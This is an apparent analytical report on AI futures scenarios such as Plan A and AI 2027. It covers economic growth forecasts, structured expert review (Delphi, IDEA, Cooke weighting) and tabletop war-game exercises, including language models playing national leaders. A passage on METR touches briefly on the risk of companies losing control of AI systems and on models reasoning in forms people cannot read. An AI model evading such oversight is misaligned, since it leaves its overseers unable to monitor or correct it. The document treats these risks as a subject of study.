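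Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) quantifies the case for explosive growth. It combines a model of how compute improves AI with one of how automation affects the economy, and includes the cost of adjusting to rapid investment. Epoch AI reports that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI does 30 per cent of economically useful tasks, and 30 per cent a year when AI does 50 to 70 per cent of them. The model's optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 60 times what the four large companies spent. This gap means either that investors missed a very large opportunity or that the model leaves out much of what holds investment back.

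Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, the tasks that are hardest to automate are weak links that limit everything else. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* reports their results that AI makes output about 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion may not be noticeable until after 2100. Coey objects that the model contains little about AI and that its basic parts would have been familiar to an economist ten years ago.

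The effect of weak links is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work and AI does three of them instantly. The worker still needs seven hours, so output per worker rises by only 43 per cent. If AI does half the work, output per worker doubles, and if it does 85 per cent, output rises 6.7-fold. By the same calculation, increasing AI's share from 20 to 85 per cent would raise output 5.3-fold.

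Plan A's economy grows about 5.8-fold while the AI share rises from 20 to 85 per cent. Even this strict version of weak links would allow most of that growth, though the comparison is rough because Plan A measures the share by value and the example measures it by time. The example also assumes that everyone whose task disappears moves to the remaining tasks. If a third of those people stopped working instead, output would rise only about 3.9-fold. Plan A's growth is therefore less surprising than its two assumptions, that AI takes over most work in three years and that people leaving work barely reduces output.

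Pascual Restrepo, an economist who advises Anthropic, distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which growth can continue without. In his model, AI eventually automates all bottleneck work, and growth then depends on how fast compute expands. Human wages settle at the cost of the compute that could do the same work, and workers' share of income approaches zero. The model supports Plan A's general picture, but it describes the economy's eventual state and gives no reason to expect 50 per cent growth in 2032.

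Most forecasts are far lower. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found estimates of AI's contribution to growth ranging from 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists an early estimate of 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs and one of 2.8 points from three academic economists. Epoch AI staff on a podcast expected growth of about 10 per cent a year by 2035, and joked that economists would call this insanely high and AI researchers insanely low.

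In the extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, economic growth reaches 15 per cent by 2030. Workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five people in cognitive jobs is unemployed. The paper compares this case with *AI 2027*, among other work, so it isn't wholly independent support for Plan A.

Past growth rates are a reason for caution. In a look back at the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of rapid growth from AI, the Foundation for American Innovation notes that American growth has exceeded 3.5 per cent only twice since 2001, in 2004 and 2021. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, argues that one absurd premise is reason enough to treat a whole scenario as absurd. According to Hamamoto, he would find even 50 per cent growth over five years, which is only about 8 per cent a year, extraordinary.

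His rule is too harsh for a policy scenario, because inspectors could count chips just as well in an economy that grew at 3 per cent. Plan A is also more cautious than its figures suggest. Hamamoto reports that it treats the numbers, which come from its own model, as uncertain, and is confident only that AI will transform the economy and let governments build enormous public funds.

But the dividend does depend on the growth. If GDP rose by 10 per cent in 2032 instead of 50, after years of 3 per cent growth, it would be about $41 trillion. Paying each adult the same $45,000 would then take 30 per cent of GDP, while total federal revenue is now about 17 per cent of GDP. The plan would fare worst if AI replaced office workers quickly but robots and power stations were built slowly, because people would need the money before the economy could provide it.

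*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), by two economists at Google DeepMind, judges eleven economic policies partly by whether they hold up across different scenarios. A scenario writer could test Plan A's dividend the same way, in a branch with 10 per cent growth and heavy job losses. If the government in that branch could spend a tenth of GDP on the dividend, each adult would get about $15,000. The writer would then have to say whether voters would still support the deal.

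## Organising the expert review

A scenario that specifies its diplomacy, chip accounts and economics makes claims in more fields than any one person knows. Few people could say both whether engineers can reliably wipe a server's memory and whether Canadian voters would tolerate Chinese data centres. Reviewers have to divide the work, and the order in which they do it affects the result:

1. Match each load-bearing claim to the field that could judge it.
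2. Recruit supporters, sceptics, and people from the countries and industries the plan would affect.
3. Collect a written estimate from each reviewer before any discussion.
4. Have the reviewers discuss where they differ and why.
5. Collect revised estimates in private.
6. Publish the results, with the dissents and the authors' responses.

A coordinator from outside the team should run the process, because authors can easily choose sympathetic reviewers and word the questions in their own favour. For a scenario that depends on 12 claims, with five reviewers per claim and three claims per reviewer, the coordinator would need 20 people. At two hours a claim, they would spend 120 hours in total, a small fraction of the work that went into Plan A.

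### Matching claims to reviewers

The claim table already has a column for the expertise each claim needs. For Plan A, the coordinator might extend it like this.

| Load-bearing claim | Field | Someone the plan would affect |
|---|---|---|
| China would admit American inspectors to its data centres | Chinese politics, arms control | A Chinese data-centre operator |
| A president could impose the deal on private companies | Constitutional and administrative law | A cloud provider's lawyer |
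| Canada would host Chinese data centres and keep them | Canadian politics and defence | An official from a likely host province |
| Monitoring equipment would work by 2029 | Hardware security | Engineers who would have to install it |
| A cut in compute would greatly slow AI research | Machine learning | A researcher at a leading AI company |
| Permit fees could pay for the dividend | Public finance | A robot manufacturer |

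Supporters and sceptics of Plan A find different faults. Supporters will probably look for a way to repair a weak step, while sceptics are more likely to ask whether the plan needs it at all. The people listed in the last column know things that both groups may have missed, such as how often a power meter fails by accident.

Reviewers from industry have interests to protect. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, reviewed its own AI scenarios with experts from universities, civil society and government, and excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation. This protects the review from commercial pressure but also leaves out most of the people who have trained a frontier model. A coordinator could include industry reviewers and report their estimates separately. If chip makers' estimate of the cost of inspections is five times everyone else's, readers can decide whether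 the chip makers know more or want the rule to fail.

The coordinator should publish the reviewers' names but not attach them to particular estimates, since a government employee may be unable to contradict official policy in public. Some reviewers, especially in China, may need to remain anonymous. A description such as "former arms-control official, Beijing" would still give readers some idea of their background.

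### Three methods and their results

If reviewers meet before writing down their estimates, the first or most senior speaker can pull everyone else's estimates towards their own. Structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining expert estimates, limits both this group pressure and overconfidence.

The best-known version is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. The coordinator then sends round the group's answers, ideally with the reasons for them but without names, and asks for new estimates. This repeats until the answers settle. In *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the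 later ones were much closer together. Nobody could check the answers against the truth, so the experiment showed that the method produces agreement but not whether it makes estimates more accurate.

Later experiments used questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. This is decent evidence that Delphi helps, although many of the studies used students and general-knowledge questions.

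The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a more recent variant. Each expert researches the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The group then discusses the differences, mainly to find out whether everyone understood the question the same way and has seen the same evidence. The experts revise their estimates in private, and the coordinator combines them.

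Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018). They divided 76 people into eight groups, asked them to predict 14 events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, and scored the predictions when the results came in. A group's pooled estimate was almost always more accurate than its individual members' estimates, and both improved when members made a second estimate after discussion. In a validation study for another project, repliCATS, groups using the protocol judged whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work, and they were right about 84 per cent of the time.

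Roger Cooke developed a method that gives some experts more weight than others. Each expert first answers calibration questions, which are questions from the field whose answers the coordinator already knows. If an expert gives a range for each of ten questions and is 90 per cent sure of each range, about nine should contain the true value. If only four do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tries. Cooke's method gives the most weight to experts whose ranges are reliable and narrow, and may give an unreliable expert no weight.

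In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. They set the performance weights using most of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies because they produced narrower ranges, but equal weights were slightly more reliable. A policymaker who mainly wants to avoid outcomes outside the predicted ranges might therefore prefer equal weights.

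Calibration questions about chips or data centres would be easy to write, since sales figures and construction dates come out every few months, but good ones about how Beijing would respond to an offer in 2029 would be much harder. None of these tests covered forecasts a decade ahead, so their results are strongest as support for using the methods on a scenario's early years. A sensible default for Plan A would be to follow the IDEA steps with equal weights and use Cooke's weights only for claims about hardware.

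### Four experts and one number

Much of Plan A depends on how strongly compute limits AI research. In the *Plan A* follow-up post, Thomas Larsen, who led the project, gives the team's best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute would make the intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, that tenfold more compute makes research about three times faster, implies a much weaker effect. Both could be right if cutting compute slows research by a larger factor than adding compute speeds it up, but the difference is large enough to justify asking outside experts.

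Suppose a coordinator asks four experts how many times longer it would take to get from fully automated coding to superintelligence if the leading company had only a tenth as much research compute. The experts and numbers below are invented. The brackets give each expert's lowest and highest plausible values.

| Expert | First estimate | Reason | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former AI company researcher | 7 (4–10) | Many results appear only in large experiments | 6 (4–9) |
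| Economist who studies research | 3 (2–5) | Researchers switch to cheaper experiments when compute is scarce | 3 (2–5) |
| Compute analyst | 2.5 (2–4) | Assumed that only experiments would lose compute | 5 (3–8) |
| University computer scientist | 5 (2–12) | Nobody knows how often small experiments predict large ones | 5 (2–10) |

The median of the first estimates is 4, halfway between the two middle answers. During the discussion, the group learns that the analyst misread the question. When AI systems do the research, they also run on compute, so a tenfold cut in compute means fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments. The analyst doubles their estimate, the former company researcher lowers theirs a little after hearing the economist, and the median rises to 5.

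The published entry could read: "Median 5; best estimates 3, 5, 5 and 6; plausible values from 2 to 10. One expert corrected a misreading. The economist still expects researchers to adapt." With only four experts, there is no reason to publish an average without the individual estimates. The entry should also describe what evidence would help to settle the dispute, such as the result of a company repeating a finished research project with a tenth of the compute.

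The economist's dissent matters for policy. Hamamoto reports that in September 2026 Kokotajlo urged a Senate subcommittee to get the leading companies to reduce the share of their compute that goes to AI research from around half to about 10 per cent, a fivefold cut. If a tenfold cut slows research by a factor of f, a fivefold cut should slow it by roughly f^0.7. A transition that would have taken 12 months would then take about 37 months on the median estimate, but only 26 if the economist is right. A senator could reasonably support the proposal in either case, but would have about a year less to prepare if the economist is right.

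Experts may still disagree after discussion, as they did about AI after months of debate in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. The coordinator should then publish both positions, because averaging estimates based on two incompatible theories may produce a number that nobody believes.

### What AI 2027's reviewers didn't read

Far more people read *AI 2027* before publication than read most policy papers at that stage. Kokotajlo said that about a hundred people from companies, nonprofits, universities and government had commented on it. The AI Futures Project says on its *About Us* page that hundreds reviewed the text, and names 79 of them, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. The team also offered $100 for each error found after publication, at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast,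 and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario.

Yet none of these readers raised the main criticisms that titotal later made of the timelines model. The authors said afterwards that they had sent the model's write-up to everyone who got the later drafts of the story, but that almost none of them seemed to have looked at it. The authors had put only about 5 per cent as much effort into the model as into the story. They asked a few people, notably forecasters at FutureSearch, to review the model specifically, but mainly wanted them to estimate its inputs, not to question its design.

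The number of reviewers is a poor measure of how well they checked any one part. A hundred people who are free to comment on anything will mostly comment on the story, because it is more fun to read. If the coordinator had paid two of them to rerun the model with a different starting horizon, they would probably have found the problem in an afternoon.

Kokotajlo also mentioned that Gary Marcus, one of the 79, had read a draft and liked it. Marcus later became the source of the calculation that the scenario had almost no chance of happening. A sceptic can enjoy a draft and disbelieve nearly everything in it, so his approval is uninformative unless he also says which claims he accepts.

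### The Centre for Future Generations' expert group

The Centre for Future Generations used a smaller and more structured review. It had reduced 25 possible influences on AI's future to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. These questions have 512 combinations of answers. Staff discarded the inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant combinations and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

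Twenty experts then commented on a draft they received in September 2024. Feedback sessions took place that November, and experts who missed them sent comments or had calls between January and April 2025. Everyone answered questions about plausibility, gaps and the main actors, and specialists also answered questions about their own fields. Biosecurity experts, for example, considered whether advanced AI could help someone develop a biological weapon.

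The centre reports that its staff had assumed an AI arms race between governments would end in acute conflict. Some of the experts thought a long, tense stand-off was just as plausible, so the published scenario has both endings. This makes it more useful, because governments would need different policies for a stand-off than for a war.

The centre says it borrowed elements of the Delphi method. It collected and processed feedback over several rounds, in writing and in discussion. However, its account describes no numerical estimates from the experts, and the centre chose not to give its scenarios probabilities. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the experts disagreed or whether discussion changed their views. The centre also admits that some experts dropped out and that its last updates, on events such as the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek, had no structured outside review.

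The appendix names 18 people, three of whom are the centre's own senior fellows. The list also includes Kokotajlo, Lifland, Tom Davidson and Zershaaneh Qureshi. Qureshi also reviewed *AI 2027*, and Davidson later criticised Plan A. These reviewers know the subject, but if the same few people review every AI scenario, they will tend to miss the same things. The centre also thanks Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, for contributing several experts, but lists none of the 18 under that organisation.

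At least one mistake remained after the review. The centre's list of questions defines a narrow American lead as less than a year ahead of China, but its explanation of the discarded combinations defines it as at least a year. The first definition is clearly the intended one. Experts asked about plausibility and gaps have no particular reason to compare definitions, so someone should have the job of checking that they match.

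### What AI 2040 discloses

The AI Futures Project writes on the front page of *AI 2040* that it learned from experts at major American AI companies, policymakers, national security experts and AI policy leaders, as well as from role-play exercises and direct experience at OpenAI. The page doesn't name these people or identify which parts they checked, so a reader can't tell from it whether anyone who knows Chinese politics approved the claim that Beijing would accept the deal.

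The project discloses more about its authors. According to Hamamoto, the site's About page lists Larsen as having the final say, Romeo Dean as leading the work on verification and the economic modelling, and Brendan Halstead as leading the modelling of covert projects. This helps a critic send an objection to the right person. The page also has a log of corrections, but it starts at publication and so omits what reviewers changed before then.

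After the scenario was published, an author of an earlier proposal for deterring dangerous AI projects complained that he had told the team his proposal overlapped with its idea of mutually assured compute destruction, and that the scenario still didn't cite his work. The team may have had a reason. If it had published the comments it received, with a line of response to each, readers could judge that reason.

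After the release, the AI Futures Project promised to respond to comments and critiques, and it has answered many. Hamamoto describes its reply to Séb Krier, an AI policy commentator who argued that presenting a plan as a story commits its authors to their assumptions and hides gaps in the reasoning. The team later softened the reply's tone and withdrew two of its claims. Withdrawing a claim gives readers better evidence that authors are listening than merely thanking critics does.

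### Can private comment replace peer review?

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog passed on a complaint that people who warn of extinction from AI rarely publish in refereed journals and seem averse to peer reviewers. The reader also said that the economist Tyler Cowen thought *AI 2027* should have been submitted to a journal, and that Mowshowitz argued the public debate served as its peer review.

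Oliver Habryka, who helped to build the *AI 2027* website, defended the review process as the most intense he had seen for any big writing project, with comments from dozens and perhaps hundreds of people over dozens of drafts. Another reader asked whether those comments had caught the faults titotal found, and he said he didn't know.

His defence is a good answer to the charge that *AI 2027* avoided criticism, but not to the charge that nobody checked it systematically. A journal editor chooses the referees, expects an answer to each objection and can refuse to publish. *AI 2027* chose most of its own reviewers and could ignore any comment.

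Journal review also has weaknesses. For *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers medical papers with nine deliberate major errors. On the first paper, the average reviewer found fewer than three. If each of three referees had a 29 per cent chance of finding a given error, and they worked independently, all three would miss it about 36 per cent of the time. Journal review can also take a year, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved by more than a year in that time. Few journal editors would know which referees to choose for 90 pages about chips, diplomacy and dividends.

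Kokotajlo replied to the complaint by saying that prestige was not his strength, and that prominent scientists such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were already warning about the risks. But the reader was worried that people outside the field can't easily tell a careful forecast from a careless one, and that if they have to wait to see what happens, it may be too late to act. A review that non-specialists can inspect would help them now, whoever the reviewers are.

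A climate researcher suggested something between the two systems, in which experts, including sceptics, would publish their comments alongside a scenario. Kokotajlo called this a good idea and said the team might do some version of it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already publishes review comments with the authors' responses. The first volume of its latest assessment, published in 2021, received 78,007 comments. An AI scenario could do the same on a much smaller scale, with 60 estimates and a few hundred comments.

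The AI Futures Project could also split the material for review. A journal or conference could referee the growth model and the estimates of hidden compute, which are ordinary technical work, and the story could go through the six steps at the start of this section.

### Ajeya Cotra on research transparency

Some of the best comments on Plan A deal with only one part of it. For example, *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, discusses the rule that companies must make nearly all AI research public. Cotra works at METR and had just spent months assessing the risk that AI companies could lose control of their systems, with the companies' cooperation.

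METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was closely connected to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasons in a form that people can't read, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said that theirs didn't. But it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of hers compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner about any doors that might be unlocked. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. When outside colleagues saw the material, they raised many points that the group had missed.

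From this experience, Cotra argues that full transparency would help scientists agree sooner on which practices are dangerous. She says checking whether companies were following the rules would be almost trivial, because researchers at rival companies would have the knowledge and motive to expose a breach. But she thinks full transparency is unlikely, because the government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system of outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop.

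This is useful because she judges one mechanism, says what her opinion is based on, and describes the mechanism's benefit and drawback. The authors could add her evidence to the relevant rows of the claim table. A coordinator would still want numbers from her, such as how many months sooner scientists would notice a dangerous practice.

The coordinator would also want a second opinion on the "almost trivial" claim. Cotra is used to having too little information, whereas regulators under Plan A might have too much. One reader of the scenario imagined academics e-mailing the American regulator that an Indian model seemed subtly smarter than its published research explained, while others complained about bias in a European model and a data centre harming fish. Transparency would still help, but somebody would have to work out which e-mails were important.

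### Comparing the plan with its rivals

Reviewers who see only Plan A can say whether it is plausible, but a government has to choose between plans. The AI Futures Project asks critics to compare Plan A with the best existing plans, not with a fantasy in which nobody makes hard choices. That is reasonable but difficult. The day after the release, Larsen wrote in the *Plan A* follow-up that nobody had publicly worked through any of the other proposals, including those from OpenAI and the White House, in nearly as much depth.

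Differences in detail distort a comparison between proposals in both directions. Critics can see problems in Plan A, such as the missing procedure for disputes, partly because it is detailed. A two-page proposal may have worse problems that nobody can see yet. But the detail can also make reviewers too generous to Plan A.

Larsen called for a large set of competing scenarios and named four plans that might be as good as Plan A. The last two columns list where each plan might do better or worse.

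| Rival plan | What happens | Possible advantage over Plan A | What its story would have to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite halt | Frontier AI stops advancing for at least a few years | Simpler rules | What would allow work to resume |
| Domestic-first Plan A | Washington regulates its own companies, then seeks a deal if it needs one | Can start without China | What happens if China doesn't slow down |
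| GPU arms control | Countries limit their stock or production of AI chips | Less compute to misuse if the deal fails | How to handle improving algorithms |
| CERN for AI | One international project builds frontier AI and others stay well behind | Fewer sites to inspect | Who controls the project |

The second plan deserves a full scenario first, because the team that wrote Plan A has moved towards it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he might regret having nothing important happen in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would be easier to get and would make a deal more likely. Two days after that interview was recorded, the team published tentative proposals for regulating American companies. If they are right, the published Plan A may not be the best version of their idea.

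To compare the plans fairly, a supporter of each could describe it in ten pages, using the same starting year and assumptions about AI progress. This would mean shortening Plan A. Each writer would then add the same two shocks, perhaps a crisis over Taiwan and a breakthrough that makes training much cheaper. The same reviewers would estimate the same outcomes for every plan, reading the plans in different orders so that no plan always came first. If they rated the halt and Plan A about equally, politicians might choose whichever was easier to pass. Knowing how the plans compare would be more useful than knowing whether either was plausible alone.

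### Signs of a weak review

A reader who sees only the finished scenario can still look for signs of a weak review. If the scenario doesn't name its reviewers, nobody can check their expertise or their connections to the authors. If it has no record of changes, the reviewers may have found nothing, or the authors may have ignored their comments. If the reviewers praise the scenario as a whole without judging any of its parts, they may not have read the supplements.

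| Sign | *AI 2027* | Centre for Future Generations | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named reviewers | 79 | 18 of 20 | Only kinds of people on the front page |
| Record of changes | Detailed corrections to the timelines model, after an outside critique | A few important changes described | Corrections since publication |
| Judgements on parts | Mostly from outside critics, after publication | Specialists answered targeted questions, but the centre's account doesn't give their answers | From outside critics such as Cotra and Davidson |

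None of the three published a table of reviewers' estimates for the claims its conclusions depend on. The AI Futures Project is best placed to produce one for *AI 2040*, because it has already listed the plan's assumptions in a supplement and its critics have identified many of the claims that matter. It could start with the compute question, on which its own authors have published figures that differ by a factor of two.

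## Using role-play exercises to test how actors behave

In a tabletop exercise, participants act for governments, companies or AI systems as a scenario unfolds, and an organiser tells them what their decisions lead to. A reviewer can put the chance that China admits American inspectors at 60 per cent, but a participant acting for China has to decide whether to let them in. Because the scenario's writers no longer choose everyone's next move, an exercise can produce a refusal that none of them thought of.

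### How an exercise works

To test the inspections in Plan A, an organiser would first choose the roles, perhaps the Chinese leader, the head of state security, a technology minister and an American envoy. A written brief sets the starting date, the size of the American lead, what each side knows about the other, and the terms on offer. Each player receives a private aim. The security chief might want to keep foreigners out of any building the military uses, while the technology minister wants American chips. These aims give the Chinese team something to argue about, as a real government would have.

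The players then make their moves, often in writing and at the same time, so that nobody can wait to see what a rival does. The organiser adjudicates, using judgement, fixed rules or dice to decide what happens as a result. If the Chinese team admits the inspectors but moves half the chips out the night before, the organiser decides whether the inspectors notice. After a few rounds, the players drop their roles and explain in a debrief what they were trying to do. A team may have refused inspections because it feared spying or because it misread the brief, and the organiser may not find out which until the debrief.

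The AI Futures Project runs a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. It starts in April 2027 in the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The project chose that date because it doesn't expect governments to consider extreme moves much earlier. Players have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war.

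The AI Futures Project has run over 30 of these exercises, and more than a dozen of them, with hundreds of participants, informed *AI 2027*. The project's account doesn't identify any passage of the story that came from an exercise, so a reviewer can't tell what the exercises changed. In its essay on scenario scrutiny, the project argues that the exercise produces stories roughly in equilibrium, because each participant follows the incentives of one role. But participants follow the incentives they think the role has, and a journalist playing Xi Jinping may misjudge Xi's.

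### What players notice

Exercises are good at exposing unclear rules. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members in a scenario where criminals were launching cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

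The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. A scenario's author can easily miss the lack of a definition, since the author already knows that the events are a crisis. A Cabinet playing through Plan A might spend the first two AI scares debating whether they counted as crises.

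An exercise without role-play can also reveal a move that a scenario's authors missed. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and Cabinet, brought together about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, the organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers into 30 possible futures, then chose five for discussion. Their account describes no assigned roles, moves or adjudication, so the day was closer to scenario planning than to a game.

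One group discussed a superintelligence that only the United States controlled. It suggested that the United States might agree with its rival to destroy the system, but only pretend to do so and carry on in secret. Inspectors who count chips would not catch this, because they would have to confirm that every copy of the model was gone. Plan A could add this move to its story and examine whether its inspectors could detect it.

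The group that discussed a superintelligence under Chinese control identified no benefits, and some members called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". The group that discussed one under American control debated the benefits, though it also feared nuclear strikes. The two governments may well differ that much, but nobody was assigned to argue Beijing's case, so the discussion is better evidence of how people in Ottawa saw China than of what China would do. In a role-play, somebody would at least have had to defend the Chinese position.

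### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) is the main published evidence on AI race exercises. It covers 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, played between September 2020 and July 2024, in which states and companies race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Two teams play states and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. In each turn, a team takes two policy actions of its own invention and divides its research effort among possible technologies. Teams commit before seeing what the others have done, and they can keep their actions secret. The facilitator works out the results using dice and scores for each team's budget and military, cyber and diplomatic power.

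For the study, the three lead facilitators each listed what they had noticed, and a colleague who had not run any games helped them sort the lists into 12 recurring patterns. Teams stole one another's research in most games, companies sided with their own governments, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same turn. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress without stopping it. Other patterns bear more directly on Plan A, but each could be a result of the game or its players.

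| Recurring pattern | What in the game may have encouraged it |
|---|---|
| Governments react late | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| The bloc that is behind attacks the leader | Teams have victory conditions |
| American elections upset agreements | The rules hold an election every two turns and settle it partly by dice |
| China pursues AI safety more consistently than the US | Mostly European and North American players portrayed China |
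| Parties to a treaty cheat | The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply |

The last row matters most for Plan A. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or build advanced AI together, the facilitator could run a "defection check", in which cheating was easier if the parties had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. This is a good reason to ask, for every year of Plan A's story, which party would most want to cheat and how. It is weaker evidence that real governments would cheat, because the check prompts players to consider cheating and they face no consequences after the game.

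In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to release the most advanced AI a chance to delay, and no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern. Many of these players worried about AI in real life, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where that worry is common. Their roles seem to have influenced their decisions more than their own opinions did. The end of the game may also have discouraged delay, since a team that waited past the last turn would gain nothing.

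Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. The facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they had compared notes for years, so their three lists were not independent. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, educated and affluent. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere in Europe or in Singapore, and eight entirely online.

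The facilitators also noticed that players were more comfortable portraying Western leaders than Chinese ones, and that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican. Their portrayals of the Politburo therefore deserve a good deal of suspicion. Yet the facilitators say the games made them more accepting of China winning an AI race, and they had observed that teams playing China took safety seriously. I would give that observation very little weight until Chinese players have behaved the same way in these games.

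### Why a count of games is not a probability

In around a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to gain control of its chip factories. This doesn't mean that the real chance of invasion is one in three. If the exact figure were 14 games out of 43, the usual statistical margin would run from about 19 to 47 per cent, but that margin covers only what would happen in more games with the same rules and similar players. It leaves out the possibility that the rules are wrong or that Xi thinks differently from a graduate student in Cambridge. Counts of election results also partly reflect dice rolls.

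Facilitators can change the result as much as any player. In Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in 2002, a retired general playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. Because thousands of troops were waiting to train, the organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. A count of victories would therefore have reflected the organisers' decisions.

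Low stakes distort play in a less predictable direction. A player who refuses inspectors and starts a war faces no real consequences, so some players will gamble to make the exercise more interesting. Others will be more generous than a real leader, who could lose power by looking weak. Adding more players or groups won't correct for this, because the stakes are low for all of them.

A game can still give a correct warning. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution, a speaker describes the Sigma war games of 1964, which suggested that American intervention in Vietnam would be long, expensive and unpopular at home. Senior members of Lyndon Johnson's administration took part and ignored the result. But people remember the games that came true, and a success rate must also count the ones that didn't. Officials in 1964 could have used the reason behind the warning, that gradual bombing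 did little to weaken the Viet Cong, because they could have checked it against other evidence without knowing how often war games are right.

### Language models as players

Senior officials are hard to recruit for role-play exercises, but a language model can play a hundred games overnight. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest comparison between models and people. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a simulated crisis with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models played the same game by simulating whole teams, with 80 games for each set-up.

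The researchers compared how often the teams chose each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from the experts on 16 of them, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less. The simulated players also argued very little. Giving them extreme personalities, such as pacifist or aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference. Models like these could hardly play a cautious minister and a suspicious security chief differently. All three models are old, and a current one might do better, but an organiser would have to test that first. The study had no teams of novices, so it doesn't show whether experts are worth recruiting.

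A more recent experiment gives a reason not to use models alone to test inspections. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Their options ranged from surrender to nuclear war, but no model ever chose to accommodate its rival or withdraw, even under acute pressure. If such a model played Beijing and turned the inspectors away, the refusal might come from this habit rather than from anything about China.

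The models' results also depended on how Payne set up the game. Without a deadline, Claude won every game against rival models and GPT-5.2 won none. With a deadline, Claude won only a third of its games and GPT-5.2 won three quarters. Each figure is based on four to eight games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changed what models decided.

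One exercise did include an inspection. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University set 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives against ChatGPT, which played Russia. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the exercise, in which Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norway's Arctic economic zone. When Norway tried to board and inspect the platform, ChatGPT had Russia send armed coastguard ships to block the way, protest to the UN Security Council, ban exports of Arctic crude oil, release staged footage and begin deniable underwater operations.

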